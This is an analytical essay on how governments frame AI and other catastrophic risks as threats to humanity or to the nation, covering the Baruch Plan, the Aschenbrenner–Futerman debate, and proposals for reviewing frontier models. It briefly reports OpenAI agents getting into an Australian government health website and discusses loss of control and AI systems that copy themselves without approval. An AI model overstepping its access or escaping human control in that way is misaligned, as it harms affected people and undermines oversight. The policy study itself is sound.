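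The memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reprints Sears's summary of the argument. Because no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, the great powers decide together whether one exists. Their leaders hear two accounts of the danger. In the humanity account, the technology itself is the threat, and countries should jointly restrain themselves. In the national account, the threat is a rival who might get more of the technology, and the remedy is to get ahead of that rival. Sears argued that the great powers can agree to act when the humanity account prevails, but that they fear each other more than their shared danger when the national account does.

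He thought that three conditions affect which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the government and what they want, and what leaders believe about threats.

Sears examined ten cases, three of them in detail (atomic energy, biological weapons and AI). The table's middle column follows his judgement of whether the great powers came to treat each issue as a threat to humanity and acted on it.

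| Case | Did the great powers agree? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | No | An arms race |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partly | The 1968 treaty slowed the spread but did not stop it |
| Biological weapons | At least partly | A ban in 1972, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Ozone hole | At least partly | The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out most of the chemicals responsible |
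| Nuclear winter | At least partly | Large cuts in arsenals later, but thousands of warheads remain |
| Global warming | No | Several treaties, while emissions kept rising |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | A treaty without any nuclear-armed country |
| Artificial intelligence | No, as of the thesis | No binding agreement between the great powers |
| Climate emergency | No | Many declarations, few emergency measures |
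| Biodiversity loss | No | Agreed targets that countries mostly missed |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a colleague, Belfield (2023) doubts that the ban on biological weapons succeeded, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests that the list omits a success, the agreement to limit ballistic missile defences.

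The successes also required the great powers to give up relatively little. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons protects the countries that already have them. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. Chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that destroy ozone. The great powers may protect humanity mainly when doing so serves their national interests. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. He wants to replace deterrence with a shared security arrangement, but he thinks states will accept this only if they see it as serving their own national security. If he is right, Sears separated the two accounts too sharply.

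The cases Sears counts as successes are also less exceptional than the theory's language suggests. Governments negotiated the ozone treaty in the usual way, legislatures approved it, and scientists debated the evidence in public. If exceptional politics means setting aside rules that would otherwise bind, this was ordinary politics about a very serious subject.

### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control was much more radical. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission for this, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. The General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, in January 1946, and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals.

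The American proposal began with a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee. Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking. The consultants concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from cheating, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could be used for either power or bombs. They therefore proposed an international authority to control uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to national governments. A country could still seize the plants on its territory, but other governments would see it happen and have perhaps a year to respond before the country could make a bomb.

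President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a phrase Lewis-Jones quotes at the start of his article.

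This was a full securitizing move with humanity as its referent object. It also asked countries to set aside important rules: the veto that the UN Charter, signed only a year earlier, gave the permanent members, and the control that states had always had over their own mines.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later. He proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The two governments disagreed mainly about the order of events. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits and industry to foreigners while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody else was making any. On 1 July the Americans tested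 an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which must have made disarmament look like a lower priority for them.

At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked it. The commission stopped meeting in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, and the United Nations dissolved it in 1952.

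Sears's three conditions describe the situation well. The balance of power was unstable because both sides expected the American monopoly on the bomb to end. The scientists who favoured international control had less influence than the officials who wanted to keep the bomb. Truman and Stalin each put their own country's survival first. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

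The case gives less support to the idea that word choice mattered. Baruch spoke about humanity in very dramatic terms, and his plan failed. The two governments had good reasons to distrust each other and might have failed to agree whatever words they used. If Washington had been fully convinced of the danger to humanity, it could have built fewer bombs, but it could not have created international control without Stalin, who seems never to have seriously considered it.

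Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, use the same negotiations to support a different explanation. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that the world will continue indefinitely, so someone who says that humanity's time may run out is questioning the system itself. Politicians who work within it tend to "eternalize" such a threat, treating it as something the world can live with. This helps explain how leaders got used to the bomb, but it would be hard to show that ideas about time did more than distrust to defeat the plan.

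### Futerman's criticism of Aschenbrenner

In 2024, Futerman used Sears's thesis to argue that Aschenbrenner's essay was dangerous as well as wrong. By his count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, but three of those uses refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to everyone.

These counts are easy to reproduce, but they leave out a good deal. Aschenbrenner wrote a whole chapter on controlling systems smarter than people, which he could do without using the word "humanity". His three principles of "AGI realism" are better evidence: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and people must not "screw it up". Only the third is about the danger of the technology itself.

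Futerman also argued that the essay helps create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be so expensive that building it might take a huge national effort. Governments would probably make that effort only if they believed their survival depended on it. Futerman reasoned that if nobody persuaded them of that, AGI might take much longer to arrive and a pause would mean giving up less. This argument assumes that AGI needs government backing. Companies have kept building more capable models for profit without a national project, so removing the security argument would probably slow AI less than Futerman hoped.

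Aschenbrenner wanted to use a lead over China to make time for safety work. Futerman argued that supporters of the Project would first have to convince Congress and the public that coming second meant ruin, then persuade the same people that it was safe to slow down. He doubted that a security establishment would make this change. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany could no longer build a bomb, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" when their own country was ahead.

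Nixon's decision on biological weapons shows that a country can give up a weapon during a rivalry. But he considered those weapons of little use, whereas Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide wars. It also matters how much time safety work needs. Aschenbrenner thought that researchers could probably solve the main problem quickly, and that a lead of one or two years might leave room for an extra six months of work. A government in a race might accept that delay. If the work took five years, Futerman's objection would be very hard to answer.

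Futerman thought Aschenbrenner also underestimated the danger of war. A country that expected a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent might attack before the system was ready. Knowing this, both governments might prefer to stop. Futerman saw one advantage over 1946, when the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up its programme first. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender a weapon the other lacks.

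### Objections to the argument

Readers of Futerman's essay objected that part of his conclusion was true by definition. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a good claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way out, but states do not respond well enough to reduce the danger. Any such failure therefore leaves people in danger. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly. He also accepted that governments might deal with a threat effectively without being convinced that humanity's survival was at stake.

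It is still unclear from the evidence whether the national account causes the failure. An analyst who already knows that the great powers failed to agree can easily conclude in hindsight that national thinking prevailed. To avoid this, the analyst needs records of what leaders believed before they decided. Ten cases is also a small sample, especially since several overlap, with two on climate change and four on nuclear weapons.

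Some readers doubted that the alternative was feasible. One did not see why Futerman thought governments could come to treat AI as a threat to all of humanity. Another saw a lot of political opposition to sensible measures and did not know how to overcome it without approaching national security officials. Cooperation between countries would also face practical obstacles. Inspectors can look for uranium mines and enrichment plants, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one doing ordinary work, and people can copy a finished model.

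Futerman replied that national securitization has a poor record even if cooperation is doubtful. He also pointed to a third option, in which governments set technical standards, require tests and protect models from theft without declaring that anyone's survival is at stake, as they do with most technologies. He feared that a race for supremacy would lead governments to neglect such measures. The third option is probably his best reply because it does not depend on a treaty with China, although ordinary regulation may be too slow if Aschenbrenner's timetable is right.

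### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, develops Sears's ideas to explain why nuclear weapons have lasted so long. Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't agree on what it will do. By the time they agree, institutions have grown up around it and change has become difficult. In 1945 many scientists and some politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded. Later leaders knew much more about the danger, but by then they had large arsenals, alliances and military plans built around the bomb.

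The article's second explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer while making any that do happen far worse. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, thinks that a large nuclear war might even cause human extinction. But the chance that deterrence will fail in any particular year may be low. If that chance is $p$ and stays the same, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ years is

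$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 1%. The risk is then about 4% over a four-year presidential term and about 63% over a century. A president who relies on deterrence gets most of its benefits now and leaves most of the risk to later generations, and the next president faces the same choice.

Ordinary voters seem to put the problem off too. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant to them, and they didn't think they could do anything about it.

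The article treats AI as a possible further case. Deterrence has to work forever, and the article suggests that control of superintelligence may also need constant work, whereas many people expect the danger to end once researchers learn to control it. Control could later break down, and a company might then release one profitable model after another, each with a small risk of disaster.

This mechanism can operate without a foreign enemy. A company can keep taking small risks for money, and voters can ignore a distant danger, without anyone mentioning national survival. The article builds on Sears's work but weakens his explanation, because governments could fail to act on AI even without great-power rivalry.

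### Human survival in warnings about AI

AI researchers have made their own claims about survival. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

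The statement names humanity as its referent object and extinction as the threat, but it contains no call to set aside a rule. A global priority could mean emergency powers or just more research. The statement is therefore an incomplete securitizing move. The USCC's recommendation is incomplete for the opposite reason, because it proposed a definite programme but only implied that survival was at stake.

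The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that AI developers should not cross, such as building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. They called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, for evidence from developers that their systems are safe, and for research on how countries could verify each other's claims.

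Most of this is riskification, though it uses the language of survival. Governments could require safety evidence and enforce red lines through ordinary laws and treaties. The scientists also came from both sides of the supposed race, the United States and China, and named neither as the enemy. But the two countries have not adopted the red lines in a binding agreement, so in Sears's terms the attempt has so far failed.

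### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, that the idea of protecting humanity can also serve the powerful. They point out that people have long disagreed about who counts as fully human, and that colonial powers committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization. Treating everyone as one threatened species also hides large differences in who creates the danger and who is exposed to it.

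They do not think that Sears can simply replace the nation with humanity as the thing to be secured. Security practices developed inside states, along with secrecy, emergency powers and a ruler's right to decide when normal rules no longer apply. Used on a planetary scale, they could become the tools of a "global security elite" that treats its own interests as everyone's. In 1946 the Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the international authority Baruch proposed, because the United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations.

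Hobson and Corry also worry about combining security with risk, because a risk can be anything that might make harm possible later. If a government treats every such possibility as an emergency, there is no obvious limit to its emergency measures.

Hobson and Corry's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 article on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagined an invention that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, as if people could make nuclear weapons at home. He argued that civilization might then survive only with much stronger global governance and the ability to monitor everyone and stop attackers before they acted. Hobson and Corry consider this "pervasive planetary surveillance" the most dramatic sign of where uncritical security thinking can lead.

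Bostrom's argument was about what might be needed if such an invention appeared, and he acknowledged that mass surveillance could help a tyrant. That condition is important but may not protect people much, because somebody has to decide when it has been met. Even a small chance of extinction can seem to justify nearly any measure, and the people who have the secret evidence may be the only ones allowed to judge how large the chance is.

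So far there is little sign that talk of human extinction has closed debate about AI. Critics attacked the 2023 statement openly, and no government is known to have suspended a rule because of it. This is weak reassurance, since most people who warn of extinction have had no power to suspend rules. Governments can seek such powers even when the threat is not an enemy. Martin notes in *Climate Change and Global Security* that opponents of treating climate change as a security threat associate the approach with secrecy, a stronger executive and the suspension of rights.

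The humanity account gives officials less reason for some kinds of secrecy. A foreign scientist who finds a fault in an American model may be helping a rival if the enemy is China, but is helping everyone if the danger is the model itself. Secrecy is easier to defend for information that would let a small group kill millions, such as how to make a dangerous virus. Hobson and Corry observe that scholars of extinction risk have proposed restricting research and the spread of knowledge.

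Claims about extinction can also narrow debate without secrecy, because discrimination or lost jobs may look trivial beside the end of the species. Sears saw this problem in his own work. Belfield recounts a conversation in which Sears admitted to "papering-over difference" to create a single humanity, and said that different communities might fear different threats and want different responses. Sears thought calling extinction a global priority required a truly global discussion, including people who disagreed with him about what to fear most.

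## The case for a security framing, and ways to keep review open

Warnings that AI could end humanity have so far led to few binding rules. People who favour a national security approach say this is because governments keep trained staff, secure laboratories and legal powers ready for threats to the nation, but have almost nothing comparable for threats to humanity as a whole. They argue that anyone who wants officials to test a dangerous model, or protect it from theft, should go to the agencies that already do such work.

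### Secrets that testers need

This argument is strongest for weapons. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb, you have to know which of its answers are right, and American law treats much of that knowledge as restricted data. An AI company's employees cannot legally see that data without a clearance, so they cannot write a good test themselves.

Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's model Claude in a classified setting and then gave the company a list of warning signs to look for in conversations. A university without access to classified information could hardly have supplied that list. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter using it could tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests, though the figure is the company's own.

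Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, claims more broadly that outside testing organizations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances is a weak objection, because the government decides who gets them. Limited capacity is a more serious objection, but it also applies to the government, since the Commerce Department's testing centre is small and poorly funded.

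Secret knowledge also helps much less with loss of control, because no intelligence agency is known to have a classified theory of why models disobey their developers. Most of the relevant expertise is in companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway argues that a review by intelligence staff, under the direct influence of industry, would be no better than trusting a few chief executives. That seems too harsh for nuclear and biological tests, where the agencies know things the companies don't, but it is a good reason not to give those agencies sole charge of everything else.

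Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends secrecy on different grounds. Early access gives the government a head start on new models, which could help it attack other countries' computers and defend its own. This is a plausible reason to keep results private, but it also gives the reviewers a conflict of interest, because an agency that hopes to use a model's hacking skills may be slow to ask the developer to remove them.

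### Theft and the spread of dangerous models

A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting weights from theft therefore also limits who can misuse the model.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists. For an earlier investigation, people inside AI companies told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work. The Harrises add that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government may know more about a new American model than the US government does.

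Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because many of the sources are anonymous and the Harrises redacted parts of their own study. A breach in April 2026 is better documented. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. The breach supports the argument for tighter security, but it also complicates the case for more outside scrutiny, because giving evaluators access to a model creates more ways for unauthorized users to reach it.

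Better protection against model theft would delay the spread of dangerous abilities for a limited time. *After Mythos*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that China's AI companies are about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so dangerous abilities may spread within a year or so even if nobody steals a model. A delay of a few months could still be very useful to people fixing software that a new model can break into.

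Protecting weights does not require exceptional measures. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) point out in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that long-standing security practices already apply to AI breaches. IAPS wants the National Security Agency to offer AI developers the same voluntary help with detecting threats that it already gives other companies. Congress could also require companies to prevent theft before they train more powerful models. Wiblin counts this idea among those most likely to win votes from both parties in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

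Restrictions on people are harder to defend. The Harrises treat the many Chinese nationals at American labs as a potential source of leaks, because Beijing can pressure their families. Excluding them might stop some spying, but it would also remove people who find faults in models, and it would punish many people because a few might spy.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who prefer managing AI as a risk, accept that national and global security claims can work together, although competition between states often makes this difficult. Securing model weights is probably the best example of a national measure that protects everyone, because a stolen model that helps someone make a virus endangers people in Beijing as much as people in Washington. The benefit to the rest of the world from a ban on selling chips to China is less obvious, because it depends on whether the United States uses the resulting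 lead to make AI safer.

### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner thought a long American lead would leave time for safety work. Fist, Khan and colleagues make a milder version of this argument in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want the United States to extend its lead over China so that it has more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. They also want it to develop ways for countries that distrust each other to check each other's compliance with agreements. None of this needs a secret national project. They also reject measures that would systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

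The Harrises write that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," because China could take each advance as it appeared and then sabotage the American effort. If they are right, the United States should secure the labs before it tries to go faster.

Futerman doubted that a government that had won support for a race would ever slow down to use its lead. A small piece of evidence now counts against him, though it comes from a company rather than a government. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In the same essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Evidently a person can believe in the race and still give up some of a lead. But six weeks is only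 about a fifth of the gap that IAPS estimates, and the president, who would have to slow a national project, opposes slowing down.

### Security without a Manhattan Project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat superintelligence as a matter of national survival but reject a Manhattan Project to build it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and the Pentagon.

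Hendrycks and his colleagues expect that China would notice an American crash programme to build superintelligence, because a huge guarded data centre is hard to hide. China's leaders would fear that the technology could make their nuclear weapons useless, so they would try to steal it before the programme succeeded. If that failed, they could disable the data centre with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb it. The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter both countries from a bid for dominance.

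They would also try to keep AI away from terrorists, for example by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. They want the United States to compete with China in ordinary ways, such as making more chips at home.

The deterrent may be weaker than its proponents hope. A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but a rival's spies might not be able to tell a data centre training superintelligence from one training a better chatbot. The rival could then act too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. The Harrises' plan makes this more worrying, because they want a national project to include from the start operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. If China planned the same way, the two countries might begin sabotaging each other well before either was close to superintelligence.

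*Superintelligence Strategy* shows that people who start from national survival need not recommend a race, as Franck and his colleagues had shown in 1945. It offers less to anyone who cares about ordinary deliberation, because under its plan intelligence agencies would do most of the monitoring and the public would have to trust their reports.

### Getting officials to listen

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, gives some support to the claim that governments act on security warnings even when they ignore others. In *What Should Be Done*, he recalls that some officials and their allies spent a year playing down the risk of catastrophe. A draft executive order leaked in late 2025 called that risk a "purely speculative suspicion". By June 2026, the administration had ordered a testing programme and used export controls against Anthropic.

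The security framing alone seems not to have been enough to change policy. Ball says he had raised the same concerns inside the White House without success. Officials changed course only after Anthropic announced Mythos and they were faced with a dangerous model. The framing may explain why the response went through the National Security Agency and covered only cyber capabilities. Ball, who thinks the concerns are legitimate, complained that companies could not find out what they had to do to get a model approved.

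People who want strict safety rules have also adopted the language of security. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate that national security and the future of American communities were at stake, and asked for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists autonomy and alignment among possible threats to national security, along with hacking and biological misuse. Under a definition that broad, a security agency would have to study loss of control as well as China. The risk is that officials accept the security label without changing their priorities.

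Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and called AI a "national emergency", according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He wants companies to suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety requirements, and he would ban superintelligence permanently. These limits would be drastic, but he is asking Congress to pass them as law after public debate.

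Testing can also be justified without appealing to security or naming an enemy, as drug testing is. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the United States has long regulated products that affect people's health and safety before they reach the market.

### The safety co-option argument

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a security framing can weaken safety checks even when everyone claims to want them. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

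Their argument is about risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power. He suggested that the risk to the public should not exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim far lower. Starr thought engineers should estimate the danger but, in a democracy, should not decide how much of it people must accept.

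Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers have taken over that decision. No legislature has set a threshold for AI, so companies and some AI safety organizations choose their own, and they use the race with China to justify accepting more risk. They also borrow terms from older fields, such as "safety case", which means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers apply these terms to much looser exercises, so a military buyer may believe that a model has passed the kind of test a weapon would have to pass. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it will leave American forces with unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit.

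The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports only part of this argument. The military did want a lower threshold, but Anthropic asked for a higher one, the opposite of what the argument would predict.

Khlaaf and Myers West are also rather generous in describing the nuclear age's thresholds as the product of broad democratic deliberation, since the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split it up. Their main point holds despite these objections. An agency with excellent secret tests still needs to know what result is good enough, and elected officials can debate that in public without revealing the test questions.

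### Designs that combine secrecy with scrutiny

People who accept the security argument can still ask for a better process than the unpublished framework provides. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but she objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion, without published thresholds or deadlines.

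| Design | Who sees what | Who can object | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules, classified tests | Everyone sees what triggers a review; officials see the tests | A developer or critic who thinks officials misapplied the rule | An agency or court can compare the decision with the rule |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Reviewers see the tests; the public sees a summary at most | The reviewers | Officials still decide, but have to answer a written objection |
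| Inspectors in companies | Inspectors see models and safeguards during development | Inspectors, or a company that disputes a finding | Repairs, a penalty or a court case, depending on the law |
| Incident reports | An agency sees details; others may see an edited version | Employees, victims and outside experts | An investigation or a change in the rules |
| Reports to Congress | Members with access see secret parts | Legislators | Hearings, conditions on money or a new law |
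| Expiry dates | Legislators see the case for renewal | Anyone who can vote against it | The power ends unless Congress renews it |

De Mooy uses export control as the model for published rules. For decades the government published the encryption strength or computer performance above which an exporter needed a licence, but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise announce which hacking abilities trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

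Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he and a Republican colleague introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Otherwise, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations first. These rules would protect developers more from delay than from mistaken findings. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Ball prefers a civilian agency that does most of its testing in unclassified settings, because he thinks classified tests could turn into a licensing system. Under OpenAI's plan, the Commerce Department's testing centre would evaluate the most capable models and recommend repairs, but could not block a release.

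In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests that outside reviewers with security clearances assess the government's tests. They would come from federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for "trusted partners", so that a hospital or bank could see why officials had turned it down.

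These centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the Pentagon, which pays for much of their work. A centre that often embarrassed its sponsor might worry about losing its next contract. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the reviews separately and receiving any dissenting opinion directly.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in November, would place federal examiners inside AI companies. Civilian and security agencies would first have six months to publish a hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear plants and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, with required safeguards at each level. The examiners would then check those safeguards during development, with full access to facilities and models. The proposal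 limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions.

The proposal adds independent testing of military AI before use. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability. But the proposal does not explain how a company could contest an examiner's finding, or what the public would learn about it.

Brundage (2026) and many co-authors warn that outsiders have no reliable way to check developers' claims about safety and security. Inspectors would fill this important gap, but there is less agreement on who should employ them. ARI (2026) would start with government examiners and let accredited private firms assist only once there are enough of them to resist capture by the companies they check. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that AI companies pay for but whose board has a majority of independent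 experts, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to that of employees.

Anthropic's draft bill sets out an unusually clear procedure for halting a dangerous model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this procedure, because officials had forced it to withdraw two models that summer without going to court. Still, the procedure would give both sides a hearing, which the June order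 did not. The bill would also override some state laws, and its high threshold could leave smaller but serious dangers without an emergency remedy.

Incident reporting is less burdensome and exposes fewer secrets. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report failures of important safeguards and any loss of control over AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Another bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Australia plans similar duties after OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an official review also recommended considering legal protection for people who report near misses.

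Several committees of Congress could receive these reports, or a single select committee could, as Senator John Hickenlooper proposes in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Secret briefings alone would be a poor substitute for public hearings. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that later bills failed partly because Senator Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI in private, so the public never heard why the bills were needed. It also notes that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings on national security.

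An expiry date is most useful for a power that officials may need to use before there is time to debate it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how the FRONTIER Act combines audits and incident reports with an emergency authority. If Congress put a short time limit on such a power, officials could stop a dangerous model immediately but would have to justify continuing the ban a few weeks later.

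### How similar designs have worked elsewhere

A published threshold helped outsiders correct a bad rule on encryption. In the 1990s the United States generally restricted the export of software with keys longer than 40 bits. Because the limit was public, researchers could show that it was too low. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Software companies had also lobbied hard for the change, so Goldberg's result was not the only cause, but a secret limit would have been much harder to challenge.

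The cleared experts who reviewed the Clipper chip assessed its encryption well but missed a flaw elsewhere in the system. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting police with legal authority decode them. The National Security Agency kept the encryption method secret and let five outside cryptographers study it. They reported that it was strong, and nobody found a practical way to break the full method after the agency published it in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and defeat the police access, a part of the system that the reviewers' report had not covered.

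Resident inspectors have a mixed record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, but those at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed years of warning signs that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor. When workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin lining was left to hold in the pressure. The commission had considered ordering an earlier shutdown, and its inspector general found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision to wait. Bank examiners failed similarly in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London despite having dozens of federal examiners in its offices. Successes are harder to count because there is no accident to investigate.

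Aviation provides the best model for incident reports. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Flying has become much safer since then for many reasons, so nobody can say exactly how much the reports contributed. NASA has no power to punish pilots, which probably makes them more willing to report. AI companies might likewise be more open with a body that couldn't punish them than with the Justice Department.

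Secret reports to Congress did little to stop the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. From 2006 a secret court approved the programme after hearing only the government's side, and the intelligence committees knew about it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in public whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false but could not say so without revealing classified information. The public found out three months later from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

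Two other safeguards then worked fairly well. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The law behind the programme was due to expire in June 2015, so its supporters needed a new vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. But such a body can be fragile. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without the quorum it needed to start new investigations.

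Expiry dates have been a much weaker check when the president can renew a power alone. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have kept extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The phone records law, by contrast, lapsed unless both chambers voted to keep it. When they failed to agree on another renewal in March 2020, the government lost the power.
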